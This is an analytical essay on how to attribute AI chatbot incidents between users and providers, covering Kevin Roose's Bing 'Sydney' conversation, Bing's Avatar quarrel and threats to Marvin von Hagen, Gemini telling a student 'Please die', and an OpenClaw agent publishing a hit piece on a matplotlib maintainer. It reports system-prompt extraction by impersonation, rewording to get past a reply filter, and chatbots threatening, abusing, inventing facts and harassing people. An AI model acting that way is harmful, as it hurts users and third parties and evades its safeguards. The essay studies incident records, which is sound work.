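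Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for content problems, for weaknesses that are already public, or for injected prompts with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Users can still report content problems as "AI derived harm". Microsoft considers the depth of the reply, whether the information was available elsewhere, and the "nature of user interaction" when deciding whether to investigate a report. The last factor is the closest to a rule about elicitation, but Microsoft does not explain how it affects the decision.

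These are rules about what to pay for, so a coder should not take "out of scope" to mean that the user was at fault. The companies still ask for the reports. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists jailbreaks under the affected providers' names even though it rates them "of low severity on their own".

Providers do pay for jailbreaks when the possible harm is grave. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, meaning one that works across a whole set of questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could enable misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge. Anyone who claims these rewards has elicited the output as deliberately as any DAN user did, but the companies still treat the result as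 a defect in their safeguards.

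## The New York Times conversation with Sydney, turn by turn

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. The chatbot described fantasies of hacking and sabotage, then declared that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. Roose asked one question after another rather than pasting in a character, as users of DAN did, and how much he contributed to the chatbot's behavior changed considerably during the conversation.

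The Times published the conversation two days later, and *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reproduces it with a commentary. In that copy, Roose sends 61 messages. The copy matches the quotations in his column, except that it lacks three short questions he quotes from the final reply. The column also appeared in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why*.

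### The instructions Roose could not see

Kevin Liu had already got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, and on 9 February, five days before Roose's conversation, Simon Willison posted part of the text on a blog. BGR reports that Microsoft confirmed the rules were real and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". McGregor cautions that a chatbot asked for its instructions may invent some, so the leaked wording may not be exact.

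Almost every rule in the prompt called the chatbot Sydney, an internal code name it was supposed to keep secret. The prompt also told it to identify as "Bing Search", not as an assistant, and to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". Microsoft therefore supplied the name and some of the chattiness.

One rule especially relevant to coding covers users who request harmful content or create a situation "to manipulate Sydney (such as testing, acting...)". If the reply would be harmless, the chatbot should perform the task with a brief disclaimer. Otherwise it should, for example, do something similar but harmless. Microsoft had thus anticipated that users would test the chatbot or ask it to play a part, and had decided that it should often go along with them.

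### What Roose asked for and what he got

The table divides the conversation into phases and numbers Roose's messages in order.

| Messages | What Roose asked for | What the chatbot supplied | Did it exceed the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Its code name, its rules and its feelings about them | Refusals, praise for the rules, and "How did you know that?" when he guessed the name | No |
| 8–14 | An ability it would like, what stresses it, an example of a harmful request | A wish to see images, complaints about rude users, an anecdote | Slightly: it suggested becoming his "friend and partner and ally" |
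| 15–25 | Its "shadow self", then destructive acts, then something "even more extreme" | Wishes for freedom and power, a list of crimes, and two lists that disappeared from the screen | Hardly |
| 26–30 | More of the same, "as a friend", then forgiveness | Requests to stop, accusations, then a reconciliation | Yes, in the accusations |
| 31–41 | Its favourite employees and their names, then what it could do without rules | Invented employees, grievances, claims that it could hack any system | Yes, in the inventions |
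| 42–46 | A secret, then the reasons for its pretence and its love | A declaration of love, then an explanation | Yes, in the declaration |
| 47–58 | An end to the talk of love, or another subject | More talk of love, every time | Yes, against his wishes |
| 59–60 | Search mode and help buying a rake | Advice on rakes | No |
| 61 | Nothing, though he remarked that it seemed to want to talk | Another declaration of love | Yes, though he had left an opening |

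The chatbot's early replies drew heavily on its system prompt. When Roose asked how it felt about its rules, it said they helped it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging", repeating one of those rules. Its wish to see images reflected a rule against putting images in its replies. Its example of a harmful request, a joke that would hurt a group of people, also came from the rules.

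At message 15, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of themselves that a person represses, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot first gave a tame answer, summarising some web results, saying "I'm just a chat mode", and offering a few guesses about what its shadow self might be. Roose then asked it to "tap into that feeling" and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It was only after this request that the chatbot gave the speech about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive. It began the speech by warning that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", which looks very much like the disclaimer the system prompt required.

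Roose praised the chatbot for being "honest and vulnerable", asked it to stay in its shadow self a little longer, and asked who it most wanted to be. It said it wanted to be human. In his column, Roose reports this wish but not his question, so a coder who read only the column would probably think the chatbot had volunteered it. But the chatbot did introduce some of the dark material itself. It was the first to mention destroying things, five messages before Roose asked it for "a destructive act".

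The chatbot answered that request with a list of crimes, which then vanished and was replaced by a stock refusal. Roose asked twice to see the deleted answer. When that failed, he reworded the question as a hypothetical and assured the chatbot that answering would not break its rules. The new list stayed on the screen and still included hacking and misinformation. Rewording a request to get past a safeguard comes close to a jailbreak, even though Roose said he wanted no rules broken. The safeguard was also weak if a change of wording was enough to defeat it. The list contained no instructions, and Roose notes that Bing could not do any of the things on it.

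Between messages 23 and 28, the chatbot asked Roose in four replies to change the subject or leave it alone. He carried on after the first three, once by asking it "as a friend" to continue, and apologised after the fourth. Whether or not the chatbot had feelings to hurt, these requests are strong evidence of elicitation because they show that the model had moved away from the dark character and that Roose worked to bring it back. He did not ask the chatbot to call him "pushy or manipulative", but it was responding to what he had just done.

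Roose then turned to a lighter topic and asked the chatbot about the people who built it. It invented an Alice Smith, a Bob Jones and a Carol Lee, and told funny stories about them. When Roose could not find them on the companies' websites, it claimed that these were false names its makers used with it. Roose had asked for facts, so the invention is attributable to the system. He did more to prompt the resentment in the next few replies. He told the chatbot that its makers were treating it unfairly and were probably afraid it would "become too powerful and betray them", and it repeated his sentence almost word for word and added to it. He then asked what it could do without any rules, and it claimed it could hack into any system on the internet.

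### A secret, and twelve attempts to change the subject

In the log, the chatbot builds up to its declaration of love gradually, although Roose wrote in his column that it came "out of nowhere". The chatbot had twice ended a reply by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it. At message 42 he answered, "i trust you and i like you!" It then offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He said any of them would do, but suggested starting with a secret it had never told anyone. After more build-up, it said that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him. Roose already knew the name Sydney and had used it in his third message.

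Roose had helped make the conversation intimate by offering friendship, encouraging vulnerability and asking the chatbot for a secret. This made affection more likely, and later experiments on other models found that talk about a model's own nature tends to move it out of character. But Roose had not mentioned romance or specified what the secret should be about. The chatbot had suggested becoming his "partner" thirty messages before it answered his request with a declaration of love.

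In his next two messages he asked why it was pretending to be Bing and why it loved him, so he prompted the talk of love in those replies. From message 47 he pushed back. In seven messages he raised objections: he didn't believe it, the situation was weird, he suspected manipulation, it didn't know his name, he was married, he was happily married, and he was not in love with it. In the other five he tried to change the subject, once by asking for a new topic and four times by proposing Bing's new responsibilities, films, a favourite science fiction film and programming languages.

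The chatbot returned to love in all twelve replies. In two of the objections, the user also asked about its love or motives, so a stricter count would be ten. The four messages in which the user proposed a new subject are the clearest evidence, because nothing in them called for a reply about love. When asked about programming languages, for instance, the chatbot listed Python, C++ and Java, then expressed regret that it did not know "the language of love".

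Roose admits that he could have closed the browser window or cleared the conversation, but he stayed to see whether the chatbot could return to its ordinary work. Staying gave it more chances to misbehave, but that is not the same as asking it to misbehave. By this stage his messages were discouraging the behavior.

At message 59 he asked it to "switch back into search mode" and help him buy a rake. It gave sensible advice about handles and materials and did not mention love. He had named a different role, one that Microsoft had written into the instructions, and the request also called for a web search, which would have added a lot of unrelated text to the model's context. Either could explain why this worked when bringing up programming languages had failed, and a single attempt isn't enough to tell which did. But the ordinary search character was clearly still available after 58 exchanges.

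The closing relapse is weaker evidence than it appears in the column. Roose thanked the chatbot, calling it Sydney, and it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He replied, "no, but i get the feeling you do." The chatbot answered that it just wanted "to love you and be loved by you". Roose's reply came close to inviting this, so the chatbot's last answer does not belong with the twelve.

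### Two codes for one conversation

The dark fantasies came from an elicited persona. Roose named the character, asked for it without a filter, and kept asking when the model retreated. He did this deliberately, and acknowledges in his column that he "pushed Bing's AI out of its comfort zone" to test the limits of what it was allowed to say. He told The Ringer (2023) that he started after seeing screenshots from other people testing the chatbot. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he recalled that he had been assigned to test it and had planned to explore its limits.

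The declaration of love is better coded as persona drift. Roose had steered the chatbot away from its search character and towards intimacy, but he had not asked it to declare love. The twelve replies that followed come closer to a spontaneous breakdown because he had made it clear that he wanted the behaviour to stop, though his earlier messages had helped to create the situation. Counting his earlier questions as consent to everything that followed would wrongly treat his request for a shadow self as a request for stalker-like behaviour.

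In MIT's taxonomy, the fantasies fit "Other" for the entity, since they arose from the interaction between Roose and the system. Sydney's persistence over twelve replies fits "AI" and "Unintentional". Hoffmann's scheme has no category that fits the fantasies well, because Roose was not attacking anyone, but the persistence is clearly an AI failure. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the fantasies can count as a lack of robustness against adversarial prompting and the persistence as a failure to comply with contextual norms.

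The harm was also uneven across the conversation. Roose writes that it left him unable to sleep properly. He blames the whole two hours, but he describes himself as "thoroughly creeped out" only after the replies about his marriage. The case for recording the conversation rests mostly on the part he did not request. If it had ended with the fantasies, an editor could reasonably have treated it as a test that hurt nobody and left it out.

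The AI Incident Database's *Incident 477* does not make this division. It combines Roose's conversation with other testers' accounts and describes a chatbot that imitated emotions "through an unintended persona". The machine classification lists the incident as "AI" and "Unintentional", with the risk category "Overreliance and unsafe use". The first two codes fit the declarations of love but not the shadow self. The risk category doesn't fit either very well, because Roose did not rely on the chatbot or believe it. The record also lists Microsoft as the harmed party and omits Roose, who lost sleep over the conversation.

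### McGregor's improvisation reading

McGregor compares chatbots to improvisational comedy, where performers follow a rule known as "Yes. And...": they accept whatever their partner introduces and add to it. A language model likewise builds on the text so far. In this conversation, Microsoft's instructions introduced a helpful and positive character, and Roose introduced the idea that it had a dark hidden self.

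The refusals were a third factor. McGregor suggests that a separate program deleted the unsafe replies and presumes that its refusal messages then became part of the conversation. The model would treat them as its own lines and continue as a character who did not want to discuss the subject. As Roose sent more messages, the refusals became less prominent and the dark premise came to dominate. On this account, Microsoft created Sydney, and Roose turned it into what McGregor calls "Sydney noir".

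The first two-thirds of the log support this reading well. The model repeated Roose's remark about power and betrayal almost word for word. When Roose asked why a reply had vanished, it described a safety rule in nearly the same words as the leaked prompt. After the second deletion, it wrote that it had stopped because it "felt uncomfortable", which is how a character might explain a refusal that another program had inserted.

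The declarations of love are harder to explain as improvisation. A performer who accepts every premise would have accepted Roose's attempts to change the subject and his statement that he was happily married, but the chatbot replied, "Actually, you're not happily married." McGregor's explanation is that the internet is full of conversations like this and that the earlier exchanges had primed the model to get stuck in one. This is plausible, since each of the twelve replies ran to more than a hundred words while Roose usually wrote a sentence or two, so the model's own talk of love made up more and more of the text it had to continue. If so, however, the model was building on its own premise rather than Roose's.

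McGregor also claims that every reply in the log can be explained by the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online. Those three sources could explain almost any reply, including one unrelated to Roose's questions. A proper test would be to send the same messages many times, with and without the questions about the shadow self, and compare how often the model declared its love. No outsider can do this now, because Microsoft no longer offers that version of Bing. Roose suspects that his questions made an "unhinged" reply more likely, but also suggests that the model may have drawn on science fiction about an AI that seduces a human.

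Even if McGregor's account of the mechanism is right, it does not settle who was responsible. The same process produced the advice about rakes, and Roose supplied the premise there too, but nobody would hold him responsible for that advice. What each side could have prevented also matters. Microsoft wrote the instructions, chose the filter and decided how long a conversation could last. Roose controlled only his own messages, and in twelve of them he tried to end the behaviour.

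McGregor calls Roose's messages "innocent enough" and does not use the explanation to blame him. He advises people to treat a chatbot's output as "the intentional result" of whoever is responsible for moderating it. This is compatible with the "Unintentional" in Incident 477, because the database's field records whether anyone expected the outcome, while McGregor is saying who should answer for it. His advice works well for Roose, who meant no harm. It would need an exception for someone who coaxed a chatbot into helping with a fraud, because the record should include that person's intent.

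### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft published its first account, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, on 15 February, a day before Roose's column appeared. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into replies that did not suit its intended tone. Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone in which people addressed it. The company added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most users would never see it.

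Roose's log only partly fits this account. The shadow self appeared at message 15, Microsoft's threshold, but Roose's question explains the change better than the conversation's length does. Reflected tone explains the friendly, confiding replies of the first hour well, but not the second hour, when Roose became drier and more doubtful while the chatbot became more passionate. The model also does not seem to have been confused about the questions, since it often restated his request correctly, as it did with films and programming languages, before returning to love.

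Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, spoke to Roose on the same day as the post. He called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said that its length and range might have contributed to the odd replies. He did not know why Bing had revealed dark desires or declared its love, but said that, in general, the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it moves from reality. Roose did this when he asked about the shadow self, but not when he asked about films.

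The word "provoked" also suggests that the users who saw this behaviour had done something improper. But Microsoft was running the preview to learn from such users, and the same post thanks people for "really testing the capabilities and limits of the service". Roose did what the company had asked its testers to do, and it would be strange to reduce Microsoft's share of the responsibility because he was thorough. By April the company had dropped the word. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) refers to "conversational drift" and says that very long sessions "can result in" replies with the wrong tone.

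### What Microsoft could have foreseen

Microsoft's best defence is that it released the chatbot to a limited group because it could not predict everything. Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". A few days later, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically find long and intricate sessions. It also wrote in its first-week post that it had not "fully" envisioned chat as social entertainment.

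The fantasies were foreseeable, even though Roose elicited them. Microsoft says it began testing the underlying model in late summer 2022 to try to produce harmful replies, then ran several rounds of tests on Bing itself before the preview. It also quotes Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, as saying that the company "knew there would be new challenges" once early users arrived. The rule about "testing, acting" shows that Microsoft expected one of these challenges, and a request to play a shadow self is an obvious example of what that rule covers.

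Nothing in the leaked rules suggests that Microsoft expected a declaration of love, so its claim to have been surprised by one is stronger. But a two-hour conversation requires no technical skill, and testers could have held one before release. By April, Microsoft was using software to simulate users in conversations with Bing, so testers could at least attempt in a laboratory the kind of exchange that Scott had thought impossible to discover there. A coder can therefore treat the declaration as unexpected while still recording that Microsoft had not limited the length of conversations.

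### The limits on conversation length

On 17 February, three days after Roose's conversation, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users who reached the session limit had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* says that most people found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Testers complained, and within days the company raised the limits to 6 and 60 and said it planned to let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

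Microsoft made the change within days, which matters for attribution because it shows that the company had a simple way to cut off long conversations. Roose had no comparable control over the model. In 2024 he wrote that Microsoft had been right to pull the chatbot back, and that he had heard of engineers at another company who listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as their top priority for a release. If the story is true, those engineers regarded the behaviour as a fault in the product, regardless of what Roose had typed.

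The turn limits would also have affected the two halves of the conversation differently. A cap of 5 turns would have stopped Roose just after he asked to see the rules. A cap of 30 would have stopped him at "can we be friends?", fourteen messages before the declaration of love but well after the fantasies about viruses and nuclear codes. Limits on length can therefore prevent much of the drift, but they do much less against elicitation, since a user who wants a shadow self can ask for one in the first message of a new session.

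## Hostility with no visible request: Bing Chat, Gemini and a coding agent

Readers can check almost every message on both sides of the Roose conversation. Most reports of a hostile chatbot include much less, often a few screenshots and a claim that the user did nothing to cause the reply. The claim may be true, but a coder can test it only against the surviving messages.

### Bing and the year of the Avatar film

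In February 2023, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing where "avatar" was showing that day. Willison (2023) quotes long extracts from the conversation in *Bing*. Bing first answered as if the user meant the 2009 film. When the user named the sequel, Bing replied that it was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that 2022 could not be in the future, Bing resolved the contradiction by claiming that the current year was 2022.

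The user disagreed five times. Bing's first four replies were wrong but polite, although one suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. In the fifth, it accused the user of wasting its time. The user then asked why it sounded aggressive, offered to give it reasons, said they had meant well, and asked how to help it believe them. Bing made more accusations and finally told the user to either apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

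The user did not ask for hostility in any of these messages. The disagreement probably set it off, but the user was right about the year, and correcting a search engine's wrong answer is ordinary. The last four messages are the best evidence because the user was trying to calm things down. In one of them the user offered reasons to believe that it was 2022, apparently by mistake, and Bing rejected that too. On this record, the case is a spontaneous breakdown with a visible trigger, and MIT's "AI" and "Unintentional" fit it well.

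Microsoft attributed such replies to long sessions and to the model reflecting the user's tone, but that explanation fits poorly here. Willison quotes only twelve messages from the user, though there may have been others, and Bing was much ruder than the user was. According to the hidden rules, the model's own knowledge stopped in 2021, before the sequel's release, which better explains the original mistake but does not explain the insults.

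Willison compares Bing Chat with ChatGPT, which had been public since November and had produced nothing like this range of strange replies. He guesses that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's manner with human feedback while Microsoft had relied more on written instructions. Even if he is wrong about the training, the comparison is evidence for attributing the hostility to Microsoft's product, since people must have contradicted ChatGPT all the time too.

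The screenshots could have been faked, but Willison thought they were genuine because they resembled other users' examples and the poster's comment history looked normal. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, an early collection of such examples, adds that their repetitive style would be hard for a person to imitate. When a reporter showed Microsoft the replies, a spokesperson did not dispute them and said the company expected mistakes during the preview (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*).

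Many people saw only a popular tweet, reproduced by Pringle, that lists Bing's worst replies and explains them with "Because the person asked where Avatar 2 is showing nearby". The tweet leaves out the argument about the year. The code would be the same, but a coder relying on the tweet would record that Bing became abusive in response to the first question, which is a much more alarming fault than the one in the log. The case for this code would be weaker if the user insulted Bing in a message that Willison did not quote.

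### A complaint from India before the launch

Microsoft had received a similar complaint almost three months earlier. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on the company's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that the rudeness followed Gupta's comparison of Sydney to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, Sydney called Gupta "delusional or paranoid".

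The record starts too late to show how the quarrel began. gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago* notes that the screenshot opens with Gupta asking to speak to the bot's creator, after the rudeness had already happened. It also gives a stronger version of the comparison, in which Gupta had told the bot that Sophia's AI was better. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Gupta became increasingly aggressive, swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it.

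An unfavourable comparison does not invite abuse, so if Gupta described the opening accurately, the first rude reply was a spontaneous breakdown. The later replies are harder to attribute to the system alone, because Gupta's swearing gave the model an angry quarrel to continue. Microsoft's point about reflected tone is plausible for those replies. Because the code depends mostly on the order of events, a coder should treat the whole exchange as drift under pressure from the user if the missing part showed Gupta swearing before Sydney turned rude.

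Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them when Fortune asked. The company did confirm that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models, so the system that insulted Gupta may have differed from the one Microsoft launched in February. Willison noted in a July 2025 update to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) that the forum that hosted the original thread had gone offline, but an archived copy remained.

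The thread also affects what Microsoft can say it foresaw. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes another forum user who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely", and a customer service representative who asked whether the post was about Bing at all. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, tweeted in February 2023 that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

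Matsakis can forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts but argues they should have known that chatbots misbehave, especially when users provoke them. That seems right, and it limits how much Gupta's swearing can excuse. A provider that expects some users to lose their temper has reason to check how its chatbot responds.

### A threat to the man who published Bing's rules

Before Bing threatened him, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had obtained its hidden rules by telling it he was a developer at OpenAI, and had posted them on Twitter. Five days later he gave Bing his name and asked for its honest opinion of him. He also asked whether protecting its rules "from being changed and manipulated by me" was more important than not harming him.

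Bing searched the web for his name and found his posts about the rules. According to Willison, it called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety" and told him that its rules were more important than not harming him. It added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

Bing ranked its rules above not harming von Hagen in response to a choice he had written himself, in wording that already cast him as somebody who might manipulate the rules. He had therefore elicited an answer of that general kind, but the answer is still a fault, because Bing could have picked the harmless option or declined to choose. The remark about not harming him first may be a garbled version of the rule on harmful requests, since the rest of that passage closely paraphrases the same rule. The threat to report him goes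 beyond anything he asked.

Part of the cause was his earlier leak of Bing's rules, which his question did not mention and Bing found by searching. Someone who saw only the question and the threats might think the model had invented a grudge. But publishing the rules was not a request to be threatened, and a coder should record it as history the system retrieved, separately from what he typed.

Under the 2026 wording of MIT's taxonomy, "Other" suits the ranking, which came out of the interaction, while "AI" and "Unintentional" suit the threat to report von Hagen. A simple experiment could have changed these codes. If Bing had made the same threats without the second question, or to someone who had not posted about its rules, von Hagen's share in causing them would be smaller. It would be larger if Bing had been friendly in both cases.

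Von Hagen's tweet gave a different impression. The version in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* says that Sydney "found out that I tweeted her rules and is not pleased", then quotes the most threatening lines without mentioning the forced choice. One of these lines has "integrity and confidentiality" where Willison's text has "integrity and safety". Either somebody misquoted the reply or von Hagen asked more than once. If he asked more than once, a coder would want to know how many times.

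### Gemini's message to a student

The Gemini case is much better documented. In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot for coursework when it told him to die. The conversation he shared, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), runs from the first question to the final reply and includes twenty messages from him.

All twenty concern a course on ageing and social work. Reddy asks Gemini to explain things in plain language, turn answers into paragraphs and "add more", and he pastes in quiz questions. He does not insult it, ask it to play a character or talk about its nature. He comes closest to complaining when he tells it to leave his punctuation alone. His last message contains two true-or-false questions, one about children who live with grandparents and one about whether people's social networks grow with age. Gemini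 answers neither. It addresses him as "human", calls him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ends with "Please die" and another "Please".

The subject matter may have contributed. Six of his last twelve messages are about the abuse or neglect of older people, and the quiz options mention threats, intimidation and physical violence. All this language about cruelty in the text Gemini was continuing could have made a cruel reply more likely. However, Gemini had answered several of these questions normally, and the last two questions were not about abuse. His questions about abuse were also not requests for an abusive reply.

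Google told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was one of them. It said the reply broke its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is an odd description of a message that is grammatical, consistent and aimed at its reader, and the term doesn't explain what caused the message. Tencent said that the user in the Yuanbao case had done nothing to trigger the insult, but in its statement Google did not say whether Reddy had.

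### Could a hidden instruction explain it?

CBS News reports that some people on Reddit and other forums suspected that the user had found a trigger for this reply, slipped in an instruction by prompt injection, or altered the output. Prompt injection means placing instructions for a model inside text that it is supposed to treat as ordinary material. Reddy denied doing anything to incite the reply. Google did not answer specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into giving such a response.

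The published record largely rules out an altered screenshot. Information Age reports that Reddy's sister posted a genuine link to the conversation along with her screenshots, and the link leads to a page that Google hosts. Google also treated the reply as real. It could presumably check its own logs, and it had good reason to mention any trick by the user that it found. Its silence about how people manipulate its product in general is weaker evidence, because a company may refuse to discuss that whether or not anyone did so here.

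A hidden instruction is harder to exclude. The shared page shows the messages but not the account settings, so a standing instruction or a saved memory would not appear. The final message also contains a stray word "Listen" and a long run of blank lines. These look like leftovers from copying a quiz page, where "Listen" was probably the label of a read-aloud button. But invisible characters in the pasted text would not show up in a print-out of the conversation either.

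If such text came from the quiz page, Reddy could have pasted it without knowing. The reply would then have been prompted, but Reddy would not have elicited it in any sense that reduces the provider's share of responsibility. A case with a hidden instruction should therefore be coded as an elicited reply, and possibly a hoax, if Reddy wrote the instruction, and as an attack through him if someone else did.

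Reddy had probably used a chatbot for this course before, in sessions that nobody has published. Some coursework he pasted into the conversation includes a sentence beginning "while I cannot personally feel emotions", which reads like a chatbot's answer to a previous assignment. There is no sign that the earlier sessions were hostile, and they would matter only if Gemini had carried something over from them.

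On balance, the evidence favours a spontaneous breakdown. Twenty ordinary messages on a page hosted by Google are far stronger evidence than the fragment from India, and no one has produced evidence of a hidden instruction. The AI Incident Database files Hindustan Times' *Google's AI chatbot Gemini verbally abuses student, tells him ‘Please die’* (2024) under Incident 845, whose title refers to a "Routine Query", a fair description of the visible messages. A log from Google showing the account's settings would be the best test of whether the breakdown was spontaneous. Resending the twenty messages from a clean account would help less, because a very rare reply might not recur in thousands of attempts.

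The harm is also clearer than in the Avatar quarrel. Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day. He and his sister worried about what it might have done to someone alone and already thinking of self-harm.

### The coding agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate accounts and tools with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the submission. Willison (2026) describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* how the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post of about 1,100 words accused him of prejudice and contained invented facts.

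Shambaugh had done nothing to provoke this. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including.

In the earlier cases, the person who received the hostility was also the person typing. Here the target, Shambaugh, was a stranger to the agent, and the instructions that shaped its character came from an owner whom nobody could identify at first. A coder who asked only whether Shambaugh had provoked the attack would have answered no and missed the owner's instructions.

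The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh printed the owner's statement in a later post in the series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The owner describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent was supposed to find bugs, fix them and blog often about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the owner usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the owner's only advice was to "act more professional". The owner does not explain in the statement why they left the agent running for six more days.

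The main evidence that nobody directed the agent is the account of its owner, who denies ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication. But one crucial sentence in that account reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The owner probably left out a "not", since the sentences on either side are denials.

### The character file

OpenClaw agents have a file named SOUL.md that describes who they are. The default version already describes the agent as "becoming someone" and includes an instruction to have opinions. MJ Rathbun's version went further, describing the agent as a "scientific programming God" and adding instructions not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, to push back when necessary and to champion free speech. It also listed, as the only real rule, a ban on being "an asshole" or leaking private information.

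The file includes instructions for a combative character, but no order to attack anyone and nothing that resembles a jailbreak. Shambaugh stresses how unremarkable it is and quotes a commentator who calls it "a very tame configuration". The agent treated a closed request as an injustice and pushed back in public, roughly as the file describes. It then researched a named person and published false claims about him, which is not in the instructions and which the file's one rule seems to forbid. The combative manner is therefore an elicited persona, but the personal attack went beyond it.

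The owner may not have written all of this. The file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and many of its lines read as if a language model wrote them. The owner claims not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared or changed. Shambaugh notes that some lines sound distinctly human, including "Your a scientific programming God!" and the one about free speech, which misspells "amendment". Language models rarely make such mistakes, so the owner probably wrote at least part of the free-speech line, even if the owner doesn't remember doing so.

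Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence for independent action is 59 hours of continuous activity, long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, and a style very different from the owner's. The agent also published an apology and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling.

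His reasons for doubting it are that the owner is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout those 59 hours, and may have made up the file. The odds are one careful victim's judgement, not a measurement. Most of the evidence for independent action shows only that a model wrote the post, which would also be true if the owner had asked for it. The apology and the absence of further attacks are more direct evidence about whether anyone was directing the model.

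| If this is what happened | Suitable code |
|---|---|
| The owner wrote a combative file and left the agent alone | Unintentional; failure of human oversight, with the owner as deployer and the file as a contributing cause |
| The agent made its own file more combative | AI, unintentional; the owner's part is the lack of supervision |
| The owner ordered or approved the attack | Human, intentional; misuse |

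A log of the owner's messages and the file's revision history would distinguish between these possibilities. Neither is public, and the providers may not be able to supply the missing information, because the owner switched between models from several companies and no single company saw everything the agent did. Without knowing which model wrote the post, a coder cannot name the model's provider with confidence.

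Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario matters little, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether a person directs it or an agent drifts into it. This is a good argument for recording the incident, and it holds for the harm he suffered, but it is less convincing for prevention. If an owner ordered the attack, the remedies are models that refuse such orders and ways to trace owners. If the agent rewrote its own character, a simple fix would be to require approval before it edits the file that defines that character.

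### What "unprompted" can mean

Coders who label an incident "unprompted" have usually seen much less than the model received, though the word implies that someone checked all of it and found no request. Gupta's screenshot began after the quarrel had started, and Gwern, in *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, lists another saved Bing chat whose poster "forgot to save the text from the beginning". Custom instructions and character files may never appear in a conversation. Memory features can bring in material from earlier conversations, and a web search can bring in a user's public posts.

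News stories also omit users' questions. In another Bing exchange from February 2023, a user showed the chatbot that it could not recall their previous session, and it replied that this made it feel "sad and scared". Pringle's article mentions the discussion of memory and then quotes this reply, but Willison's fuller copy shows that the user had just asked, "How does it make you feel that you can't remember?" The quoted line was a direct answer to that question. However, Bing had already been pleading for help before the user asked it, so the user did not cause all of the distress.

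News coverage of an incident can also introduce errors. Shambaugh found that an Ars Technica article about the attack on him attributed quotations to him that he had never written. The outlet withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. A coder who took Shambaugh's words from that article would have unknowingly recorded false evidence.

Even a complete log may not show who wrote the user's lines. Bing's rules required it to suggest short replies for the user to click, and at the end of the Avatar quarrel one suggestion was an admission that the user had been wrong. If the user had clicked it, the log would presumably have shown the admission as the user's message, although Bing had written it.

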